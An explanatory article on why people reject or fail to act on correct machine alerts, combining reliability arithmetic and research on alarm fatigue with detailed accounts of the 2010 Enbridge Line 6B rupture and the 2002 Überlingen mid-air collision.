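# When the machine is right and people do not act: rejected and stranded alerts in human-machine decision chains

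## How a detection chain works and where people can break it

Many safety systems pair a machine that detects possible problems with a person who decides how to respond. For example, software in a pipeline control room compares flow and pressure readings and raises a leak alarm, and a classifier at a chatbot company marks an account whose user writes about violence. A flag, or alert, is the machine's output indicating that a case belongs to the class it is built to detect. The operator is the person who must judge the flag or act on it. A detection chain is the whole sequence from the machine's classification through human judgement to action.

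Much of the research on such chains concerns people who believe machines too readily. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice (a common cause is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Yet under-reliance can be just as harmful. When an Enbridge pipeline ruptured in 2010, control-room staff attributed the leak alarms to causes other than a leak. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

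### The four steps

A detection chain has four steps: the machine raises a flag, an operator accepts it as true, someone with the authority to respond takes it up, and the response happens in time to help. Authority here means the recognised right to take the action a flag calls for without asking someone else first. An operator who lacks it has to escalate, which means passing the flag to someone with more authority or expertise. Escalation takes time, and the next person also has to accept the flag as true.

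People can break the chain in two ways. In a rejection, the operator decides that the flag is wrong or explains it away. In a stranded alert, somebody accepts the flag, but no adequate action follows because authority, time or staff are missing. For example, a night-shift analyst may be sure that an intruder is inside the company network but be unable to reach the manager who must approve disconnecting a server. From outside, this looks like a rejection, because in both cases the machine was right and nothing happened. But better evidence or more training in trusting the machine would not have helped, because the analyst already believed the alert.

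The probability that a true event ends in action is a product of three terms:

P(action | event) = sensitivity × P(accepted | flagged) × P(acted on | accepted)

The first term, sensitivity, is the share of true events that the machine flags. The second is the share of those correct flags that operators accept. The third is the share of accepted flags that lead to adequate action, so it covers both authority and action. All three terms refer to true events only. The formula leaves out events that people notice without the machine, and it treats action that comes too late as no action.

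### A worked example

Suppose a machine examines 100,000 cases, of which 100 are true events. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the events and misses 10. Operators accept 60% of the correct flags, which leaves 54, and act adequately on 80% of those, which leaves about 43. Of the 57 events that go unanswered, the machine missed 10, operators rejected 36, and about 11 became stranded alerts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much fixing each step could help.

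| Change to the chain | Events flagged | Flags accepted | Events that end in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 54 | 43 |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 99% | 99 | 59 | 48 |
| Every accepted flag leads to action | 90 | 54 | 54 |
| Operators accept every correct flag | 90 | 90 | 72 |

The 99% detector removes nine-tenths of the machine's misses and saves between four and five more events, while closing the authority gap saves about eleven. Because the terms are multiplied together, the gain depends on the proportional change in a term. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the result by 1.1, and going from 80% to 100% multiplies it by 1.25. A good detector has little room left to improve, and the weak term is usually elsewhere in the chain.

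The last row of the table is the most appealing and the hardest to achieve, because operators do not know which flags are correct. If management ordered them to accept every flag, they would also accept the false ones, which far outnumber the correct ones in this example.

### What a single flag is worth

The machine also examines 99,900 cases in which nothing is wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it flags 1,998 of them. An operator therefore sees 2,088 flags, of which 90 are true. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are true, is 90/2,088, or about 4.3%.

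That figure is low mostly because of the base rate, which is how common true events are among all the cases the machine examines. In the example it is one in a thousand. If it were one in a hundred, about 31% of the same machine's flags would be true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per mile would give mostly false warnings.

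In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of air traffic control alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate how many were nuisances. For flights en route, they estimated that 62% of alerts about conflicts between two aircraft and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over eleven months by a system in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false.

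Whether an operator should act on a flag that is probably false depends on the stakes. Call the probability that the flag is true p, the cost of a needless action C, and the loss that a timely action avoids L. Someone who acts wastes C with probability 1 − p. Someone who does nothing suffers L with probability p. Acting is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

act if p > C/(C + L)

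At a positive predictive value of 4.3%, acting pays if L is more than about 22 times C. If a needless shutdown costs $10,000, the operator should shut down on a lone flag when the loss at stake is more than about $222,000, even though the shutdown will be needless 22 times out of 23. The operator can first phone somebody on site, which costs far less than a shutdown and so is worth doing even when the flag is much less likely to be right.

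The rule also depends on whose losses are counted. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make their own more slowly. In the model, a doctor defers to the AI as long as the effort saved outweighs the doctor's share of the expected liability. With Xiao's baseline numbers, doctors stop deferring when that share passes 60%. Xiao assumes that the quick route is less accurate (90% against 95%), so the danger there is deference, but the same logic applies to wrongly rejected flags. If a missed event does 50 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, the organisation should want action at any probability above 2%. An operator who would carry all the blame for a needless shutdown, but feel only a tenth of the loss from a missed event, has a personal threshold of about 17%. A flag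 with a 4.3% chance of being true falls between the two thresholds, so the operator has good reason to ignore it even though the organisation should want action.

### Why operators reject correct flags

The best-known reason people fail to act on correct alerts is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after many false ones. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. They traced the problem to designers, who trade false alarms against missed events when they set a detector's threshold, often without considering the event's base rate.

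In the worked example, a designer might lower the threshold to reach 99% sensitivity, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The positive predictive value would then drop to 1.9%. If operators responded by accepting only 50% of the correct flags, down from 60%, about 40 events would end in action, and the chain would perform worse than it did at the higher threshold.

People respond to unreliable alarms in more complicated ways than the fable suggests. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it stays silent. (Later writers on over- and under-reliance use "reliance" for both.) On the simplest view, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

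Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures. False alarms damaged both kinds of response. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge themselves, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm. But they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. However, they had a gauge to check, and more than half of their alarms were true, a much higher share than 4.3%. With about eight people in each group,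 the experiment also provides little evidence about small differences.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false, yet controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, and no slower to respond. Five facilities is a small number for this comparison. The likely explanation is that controllers were watching the traffic anyway and had often begun to respond before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it. The cry-wolf effect should be strongest where the alarm is the operator's only view of the event.

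A high rate of dismissed alerts can also have causes other than fatigue from false alarms. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They describe a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug interaction warnings more often than other types of alert, although those warnings did not have the highest overall override rate. Fatigue should dull responses to all types of alert similarly. A pattern confined to one type suggests that doctors misjudged how serious the interactions were or that the warnings were badly designed, and making alerts rarer would not fix either problem.

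A second reason people reject alerts is that an innocent explanation seems plausible. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. The staff confirmed that their tools produced very many false positives, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", which are true alarms with a legitimate cause, such as an outdated program that the organisation knowingly keeps to support an old system. People who see harmless causes all day will tend to assume that the next alarm has one too.

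Operators who blame a flag on routine activity are often right. Suppose that in the worked example, some routine activity is under way during half of the false flags and a tenth of the true ones. Of the flags that arrive during that activity, 999 are false and 9 are true, so an operator who blames the activity is right 99 times in 100 but still dismisses nine real events. The activity is evidence of a false flag only because it is more common during false flags than true ones. If it were equally common during both, it would not be evidence either way. An operator therefore has to consider how likely the activity would be during a real event, as well as whether it could explain the alarm.

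Operators also know facts that never reach the machine. A controller may have just told one of two converging pilots to climb, or a maintenance crew may have phoned to say it is testing a valve. This is a large part of the case for having a human in the chain, and it means that some rejections that look stubborn rest on better evidence than the machine had. But to an operator, confidence in a first impression feels much like real extra knowledge.

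The last way people break the chain is by distrusting a machine after seeing it err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and could tie a cash bonus either to a human's forecasts (usually their own) or to a statistical model's. The model was more accurate. In the student task, its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the humans' forecasts. Before choosing, participants saw how the model had performed, how the human had performed, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less willing to tie their bonus to it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing the human err had little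 effect on confidence in the human. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose the model.

The forecasts could miss by a little or a lot, and participants chose which forecaster to back before they saw the forecasts that would count. An operator instead judges a yes-or-no flag that the machine has already raised. Logg and colleagues (2019) add that others often cite the paper as a measure of how much people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of having seen one fail. Operators of a detector with a 4.3% positive predictive value have seen it fail often, because more than 95% of its alerts are false.

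How often people reject correct advice is harder to establish than why they reject it. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, receive advice, and then keep or change their answers. They report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, while the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These results suggest that the cadets' training made them less likely to follow wrong advice but had little effect on how often they rejected correct advice.

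The first pair of figures probably overstates rejection. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts don't match that description. The 702 members of the public had five easy trials each and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice and the first answer already agreed, so a participant who kept a right answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer measure that avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the person starts out wrong, the advice is right, and the person can switch. Even good measures have so far been used mostly on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in their review.

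### Knowing that the machine was right

Everything above assumes that somebody knows which flags were correct. In an experiment the researcher knows, but the stakes are low. In the field there are two main ways to find out, and both have gaps.

One way to check whether an alert was right is to wait for the event. If oil comes out of the ground, the leak alarm was right. But this works best when nobody acted on the alert. If an operator shuts the line in time, the leak may stay too small to notice, and a correct alarm can be recorded as false. Experts can also review the case afterwards, as they did with the West African alerts. Their verdicts depend on their criteria, and often nobody asks for a verdict. Only three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether doctors' overrides had been appropriate.

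An alert can also be "right" in two senses. It can classify something correctly, or it can identify a harmful event. The benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues describe are right only in the first sense. The program really is outdated, but the event is harmless, so an analyst who dismisses the alert has not made a mistake. Anyone who claims that the machine was right should therefore specify the class it was right about. They should also have more than one success as evidence, because a detector that flagged cases at random would sometimes be right too.

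Hindsight distorts how we judge the person more than how we judge the machine. An operator in the worked example who rejected every flag would be right 1,998 times out of 2,088, but no one holds an inquiry into the correct rejections. Inquiries begin with a disaster, so they examine only flags that were true. Once the outcome is known, the alarm looks like an obvious warning and the innocent explanation looks like an excuse. The fair test under the action rule is whether p was above C/(C + L), given what the operator knew or could quickly have found out. If the loss was only ten times the cost of a needless action, rejecting a lone flag with a 4.3% chance of being true was sound, even though it turned out badly. If the loss was a thousand times the cost, the threshold was about 0.1%, and the operator should have acted even though such alarms are nearly always false.

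The test also has to take account of new evidence as it arrives. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates flags the same case, the probability of a true event rises from 4.3% to 67%. A third such flag raises it to almost 99%. An operator who was right to dismiss the first flag could therefore be badly wrong to dismiss the third. This calculation assumes that the detectors fail for separate reasons. If one faulty sensor produces all three flags, the second and third add almost nothing, and an operator who suspects the sensor needs a reading from a different instrument.

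## The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010: leak alarms explained away

When an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge broke in July 2010, staff had readings from several instruments and explained them all the same way. Line 6B, a 30-inch pipe, carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. It ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July. Alarms appeared within seconds in the control room in Edmonton, Alberta, but the staff restarted the line twice and learned of the rupture only when a gas utility worker phoned them at 11:17 the next morning.

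The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), puts the release at 843,444 gallons and the costs by mid-2012 at more than $767 million. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81% of the total, so the line would have lost roughly 160,000 gallons if it had stayed shut. The 843,444-gallon total is Enbridge's own estimate and may be low. By April 2012, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reported that crews had recovered about 1.2 million gallons of oil. If that was the true size of the spill, the restarts account for about 57% of it.

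### How the software looks for a leak

Enbridge's leak-detection software was called the Material Balance System (MBS). It relied on the fact that oil entering a section of pipe must either come out or stay inside. In simplified form, over any stretch of time:

imbalance = oil in − oil out − increase in the oil held in the section

Flow meters measured the first two quantities. No meter measured the third, so the software estimated it with a hydraulic model of the pipe, using live pressures, temperatures and densities. The software raised an alarm if the imbalance passed a threshold. The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) Group Chairman Factual* (2012) gives the thresholds as about 50 cubic metres over five minutes, 100 over twenty minutes and 300 over two hours. Those are rates of 600, 300 and 150 cubic metres an hour, so the five-minute alarm indicated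 the largest leaks. During the first restart the pumps were pushing in about 1,500 cubic metres an hour, so a five-minute alarm meant that at least 40% of that oil was unaccounted for.

The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. If the pressure falls low enough for the oil to start vaporising, a gap of vapour opens in the line, which pipeline staff call column separation. This usually happens on high ground, and often after a shutdown, when oil drains to lower places. Oil pumped into the line then fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end, and the software counts it as missing, as it would oil lost through a hole. The usual remedy is to pump harder until the pressure closes the gap, but if the pipe has ruptured, this spills more oil.

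A rupture empties part of the pipe and creates a gap, so the software also shows column separation after a large leak. Enbridge's analysts may well have been right that there was column separation near Marshall. Their mistake was to treat it as the cause of the alarms, when it could equally have been an effect of a rupture.

### From the rupture to the telephone call

At 5:55 p.m. (all times are Michigan time) the day operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown by switching off pumps along the line. The pipe broke about three minutes later, 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pump station. The station shut itself down, and three alarms appeared almost at once: invalid pressure reading, low pressure at the pump inlet, and station shutdown. The operator sent his own stop command to Marshall within the same few seconds, so the alarms looked like side effects of the planned shutdown.

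By 6:03 he had received eight more, including a five-minute MBS alarm. He told a shift lead, who contacted the MBS analyst. At 6:05 the analyst phoned the operator and attributed the alarm to column separation near Marshall. Within minutes the alarm cleared, and the operator and his mentor stopped worrying about the low pressure. But MBS alarms always clear after a shutdown, because the oil has stopped flowing. The line stayed shut for ten hours, with zero pressure at Marshall.

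A new shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. The night operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms, while the day operator said he had mentioned the MBS alarm. Enbridge did not require a written record of what one shift told the next, so there was no record to check the two accounts against.

At 9:25 p.m. a Marshall resident phoned 911 to report a very strong smell of "either natural gas or maybe crude oil". Firefighters searched with gas detectors, found nothing and left. Seven more calls followed over the next 14 hours, and dispatchers told the callers that the fire department had already looked into it. Neither the firefighters nor the dispatchers phoned Enbridge.

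The night operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. A five-minute alarm came at 4:12, and the night analyst attributed it to column separation. He then noticed an error in the software's setup, which did not reflect that staff had closed valves at another pump station, Niles, to protect an inspection tool inside the pipe. A twenty-minute alarm came at 4:16 and another five-minute alarm at 4:22. By then the line had been running for more than ten minutes with less than 1 psi of pressure downstream of Marshall. A shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping.

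More alarms arrived between 4:36 and 4:57, including a two-hour alarm. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line either had drained or was leaking. At about 5:00 he reported that roughly 396,000 gallons an hour were entering the line, and terminal staff confirmed that they had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. He shut the line down at 5:03 on a shift lead's instruction.

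After a conference call with an on-call supervisor, the team restarted the line at 7:20. The Sarnia terminal operator could hardly believe it. He had told both shift leads and the analyst that he suspected a leak, and the analyst had dismissed the idea. Five-minute and twenty-minute alarms returned by 7:36, the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 psi, and the night operator shut the line down at 7:52. Just before going home, he told the Sarnia operator, "Something about this feels wrong." At about the same time, an electrician told the control room that he had walked around the Marshall pump station, which was more than half a mile from the rupture, and found no oil.

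The operator who took over that morning doubted the explanation he was given. He went back through the pressure records to the previous evening, found the sudden drop at Marshall and showed it to a shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager replied, "I'm not convinced. We haven't had any phone calls," and agreed to start the pipeline a third time. An hour later, before anyone had done so, an employee of the utility Consumers Energy rang the emergency line to report oil in a creek. The staff began closing valves within about a minute. Enbridge's spill plan had assumed that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes.

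### Who could stop the line

A shift consisted of 22 line and terminal operators, two shift leads and one MBS analyst. The NTSB found that operators had final authority to stop the flow for any safety reason, without fear of repercussions. Shift leads managed the operators as staff and helped them troubleshoot, but Enbridge did not regularly test the leads' technical skills. An on-call supervisor ranked above the shift leads and could approve or refuse a restart.

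The analyst had no authority to stop or restart the line. He worked in the information technology department, outside the control room's chain of command, and his job was to judge whether the software was working correctly. Enbridge had created the post two years earlier, and the day-shift mentor told investigators that the job had since come to include deciding whether operators should shut down a pipeline. The night analyst also had 20 years of experience as an operator, while the man at the Line 6B console had three and a half. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice. He diagnosed the problem and proposed a remedy, and the people with the authority to act accepted both.

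Most of the failures in the chain were therefore rejected alerts, but some people did suspect a leak, and their suspicions did not lead to action. The night operator had the authority to keep the line shut and said it might be leaking, yet he went along with two shift leads, an analyst and a supervisor. The morning operator told investigators that he recognised the pressure drop as a sign of a leak. He showed it to the shift lead, then returned to his console to wait for instructions. His discovery had become a stranded alert. The line was already shut, so he needed somebody to go and look at it, but the regional manager talked the shift lead out of sending anyone.

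### How an explanation became permission to restart

The outcome of the 6:35 a.m. conference call depended on whether the MBS alarms counted as "valid" or "false" under Enbridge's control-room procedures. Staff needed approval from the on-call supervisor or regional management to restart after a valid alarm, but could resume normal operations without it after a false one.

The analysts' flowchart contained neither word. If the software showed vapour in the pipe, analysts following the flowchart were to report that the model was showing column separation and was unreliable in that state, and that the operator should decide whether to start the line. This meant the software could no longer be used to determine whether there was a leak, and the control room had no category for that situation.

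According to the NTSB's factual account, a shift lead suggested consulting regional management before trying again. The supervisor asked what the procedures required and what the analyst would call the alarm. "Just call it a false alarm," the analyst said. The shift lead then read out the procedure for such alarms, which allowed the team to resume normal operations as if the software had ruled out a leak, when it had only been unable to judge whether there was one.

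The team also chose the more lenient of two procedures that applied to the same event. Everyone on the call believed that the line had column separation, and Enbridge had an approved procedure for suspected cases. If staff could not close the gap within ten minutes, they had to shut down the line and close its valves, and the shift lead had to notify field staff so they could check for a leak. The on-call supervisor could permit a restart only if the field staff found none. The team instead used the false-alarm procedure, which did not require a field check before the second start.

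The ten-minute limit came from an almost identical accident in March 1991, when another Enbridge line ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they saw abnormal pressure or flow "for which a reason cannot be established within a 10-minute period".

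That wording has a serious weakness, because any plausible explanation ends the countdown, even a wrong one. The column-separation procedure avoided this by requiring a result within ten minutes, whatever the explanation. But on 26 July the night shift was using an unapproved draft, which let staff estimate how long the gap in the oil column would take to fill and start the ten minutes only after that. Another operator on the shift had used the draft once before, on a line that Enbridge had deliberately drained into storage tanks, where the size of the gap was known. A shift lead estimated that Line 6B needed about 20 minutes. With a 4:04 start, even the draft's limit would have expired at about 4:34, but the line ran until 5:03. The second attempt lasted 32 minutes.

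One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The NTSB called this a "culture of deviance", borrowing the phrase from research on the Challenger space shuttle accident. The practice is understandable, because whenever the cause really was column separation, staff who broke the rule and pumped for longer saw the problem disappear.

### Was column separation a plausible reading?

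By 6:05 p.m., the alarms had arrived during a shutdown, when pressures swing and the software is least accurate. The night analyst said that three out of five calls in a typical shift turned out to be column separation, a vapour gap in the line. Most operators had met leaks only in yearly simulator exercises, which did not include MBS alarms. These conditions favour the cry-wolf effect. In the InsideClimate News article *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety consultant who was not part of the investigation, said that a vapour gap can be very hard to tell from a leak and that 99 alarms in 100 are false.

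The incorrect settings for Niles gave the night shift another reason to doubt the alarms. But the analyst had corrected the settings by about the time the first restart ended, and the alarms came back during the second. The pressure gauges and the terminal's record of oil received did not depend on the MBS model.

Several pieces of evidence could have separated a harmless gap from a rupture, and most of them were available before the second restart.

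| Evidence | Expected if the gap was harmless | What the evidence showed | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | High ground, or a place with a history of gaps | Fairly flat ground and no recorded gap near Marshall | Before the rupture |
| Pressure at shutdown | Too little pressure left in the line | Enough pressure held in the line, but a drop to zero at Marshall | 5:58 p.m. |
| Reports from residents | None | Calls about a smell of gas or crude oil | 9:25 p.m. |
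| Pressure on restart | A rise as the gap fills | Under 1 psi after ten minutes and never above 4 | About 4:14 a.m. |
| Volume | Oil fills the gap and then comes out | Far more oil pumped in than the gap could hold | About 5:00 a.m. |

The location should have counted heavily against column separation. During the conference call, a shift lead said that Line 6B often had column separation at Marshall, but the company's records showed otherwise. Enbridge had lowered the maximum pressure on part of the line in July 2009. In the year before that change, staff attributed no MBS alarms on Line 6B to column separation. In the year after, they attributed three, all beyond the next pump station downstream of Marshall.

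The pressure record was the closest thing to a direct test. When pressure failed to travel along the line within about a minute during a restart, another Enbridge procedure required the operator to check how much pressure the line had held during the shutdown. Too little pressure pointed to column separation, but if there had been enough, the operator had to treat the event as a confirmed leak. The records showed that the day operator had shut the line down with enough pressure. But the night shift leads looked back only as far as the 4:04 start, and the operator on duty, who was running three other pipelines, assumed that they and the analyst had checked the rest.

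The team's own volume figures contradicted the column separation explanation. A shift lead had estimated that about 600 cubic metres had drained out of the line. The pumps had since put in about 1,600, and about 270 had come out. Filling the gap would still have left about 730 cubic metres, or more than 190,000 gallons, unaccounted for. The shift lead saw the problem and told the supervisor that they had either packed the oil into the line or "put it on the ground". Enbridge's procedures called for the confirmed-leak response if the difference between oil pumped and oil received was more than 10%, and here it was more than 80%.

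The absence of phone calls to Enbridge was weak evidence against a leak, because people near the rupture would have called only if they knew about the pipeline, recognised the smell of crude oil and knew whom to ring. Residents were complaining to 911 instead. One call from the control room to the Marshall emergency services might have uncovered these complaints, but the NTSB found no sign that any staff had tried to get information from people in the area.

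The possible losses also favoured keeping the line shut. Suppose that another day's shutdown would have cost Enbridge $1 million and avoided half of the $767 million. By the rule that compares the cost of a needless action with the loss it might prevent, the staff should have kept the line shut if the chance of a leak was above about 0.26%. If Kuprewicz's figure applied to these alarms, the chance was 1% before anyone looked at the pressures or volumes. The shutdown cost and the share avoided are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the answer.

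In 2012 Enbridge specialists simulated a leak and a column separation for investigators, and concluded that the control room had enough information to identify the leak. The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the specialists had chosen the locations in advance. What the morning operator found is better evidence, because he did not have the benefit of hindsight. He had six years of experience, and he found the pressure drop in records that the night shift also had. Column separation was a reasonable first guess on the evening of the 25th, but by 5:00 the next morning it no longer justified pumping again.

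### What changed afterwards

In the first official response, three days after the rupture, the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), ordered Enbridge to show that Line 6B was safe before reopening it. PHMSA turned to the control room in July 2012, when it cited 24 probable violations and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. Three of these concerned the failure to stop the line when the alarms came, and eleven concerned procedures that staff had not followed.

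Enbridge retrained its operators, shift leads and analysts, and doubled the number of simulator sessions. It added technical specialists to support each shift, introduced documented handovers and installed more flow meters on Line 6B. It also reaffirmed the ten-minute rule and barred staff from overriding approved procedures. Analysts may now report only whether an alarm is valid, which stops them from prescribing a remedy, as the night analyst did. But they must still choose between valid and invalid, the choice that caused trouble before, and they still need a way to report that their model has stopped working.

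Changing the default deals with that problem better. Enbridge now says in *How do you monitor your crude oil pipeline system?* that its staff treat every alarm from the automated leak-detection equipment as a leak until they have conclusively proved otherwise. Under that policy, staff who conclude that the software cannot determine whether there is a leak would shut the pipeline down. This leads to more needless shutdowns, and if those become frequent, staff will again be tempted to accept weak proof that there is no leak.

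Canada's National Energy Board (2013), which regulated Enbridge's Canadian pipelines, inspected the control room in 2012. It found that lines of authority had been unclear at the time of the rupture, but judged that staff now had the tools to avoid the same mistakes. Two other Enbridge lines had leaked badly since 2010, and control-room staff detected both leaks in acceptable time and shut the lines immediately. These results are encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a detection rate. The board also advised Enbridge to have separate procedures for ruptures and slow leaks, and to automate the analysis of column separation.

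US authorities went further in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, published by EPA (2016). It sets leak-detection requirements for the control room and new pipelines, and provides for an assessment of alternative technologies. In its summary of the case, EPA blames staff for restarting the pipeline "without confirming whether there was a pipeline failure". EPA's *Enbridge Consent Decree Section VII.G. Leak Detection and Control Room Operations* lists documents later filed under the decree, including a test report on a rupture detection system.

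In 2022, PHMSA adopted national standards for identifying ruptures. They treat an unanticipated or unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as notice of a potential rupture, unless the company has documented a need for a different threshold. On most new or fully replaced lines at least six inches across, the company must also close special valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The drop at Marshall, from nearly 500 psi to zero, was far beyond the threshold, but it happened during a planned shutdown, and the staff had an explanation for it within seven minutes. The 30-minute limit also starts only when the company identifies the rupture, which took more than 17 hours at Marshall.

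## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a controller against a collision-avoidance system

Pilots who receive a collision warning have less than a minute to act, far less than the 17 hours Enbridge's staff had to check their alarms before anyone phoned about the oil. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an order to climb just as a controller in Zurich finished ordering the crew to descend. The crew descended and hit the Boeing, whose pilots were following their own system's order to descend. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died near Überlingen, on Lake Constance.

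### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) needs no equipment on the ground. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, finds its direction with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest:

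time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

If the aircraft are also going to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues two kinds of alert. At high altitude, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. It prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre on it alone. A resolution advisory comes at about 35 seconds and, despite its name, is an order, such as "climb, climb". Over Überlingen the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. The traffic advisories came when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart, or 50 seconds at that speed, and the resolution advisories at 7.11 miles, or 36 seconds.

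TCAS assumes that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend. Because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, TCAS ordered its crew to descend so that the flight paths would not cross.

Coordinating the two aircraft's manoeuvres makes the system more powerful, but it also makes disobedience more dangerous. A pilot who flies in the opposite direction to a resolution advisory loses the benefit of the warning, as someone who ignores a leak alarm does, and also cancels the other crew's avoidance manoeuvre.

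### The last minute

Investigators reconstructed the flights from the cockpit recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | Busy with another aircraft |
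| 43 | Instructor tells the pilot to descend | No change | Starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Order to climb, as the pilot begins to descend | Order to descend, which the pilot obeys | Finishes his instruction |
| 29 | Instructor acknowledges the controller | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | Descending | Order to descend faster | Still dealing with the Tupolev |
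| 13 | Descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" | Has turned back to the other aircraft and does not hear the report |
| 8 | Order to climb faster | Descending | Busy with the other aircraft |

Within three seconds of the TCAS order to climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed it out. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "descend?", and the controller's second instruction cut the discussion short. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots, was the only one to comment on the second TCAS order.

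The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He was running two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen airport, and the phone line he needed for that was not working. Because of technical work that night, his radar screen could not show conflict alerts. An audible alert sounded in the control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

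Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received their own conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision. They believed it and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The alert was stranded because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before intervening outside their own area. According to BFU, a routine instruction could have kept the aircraft properly separated only until 13 seconds after Karlsruhe's first attempt to call.

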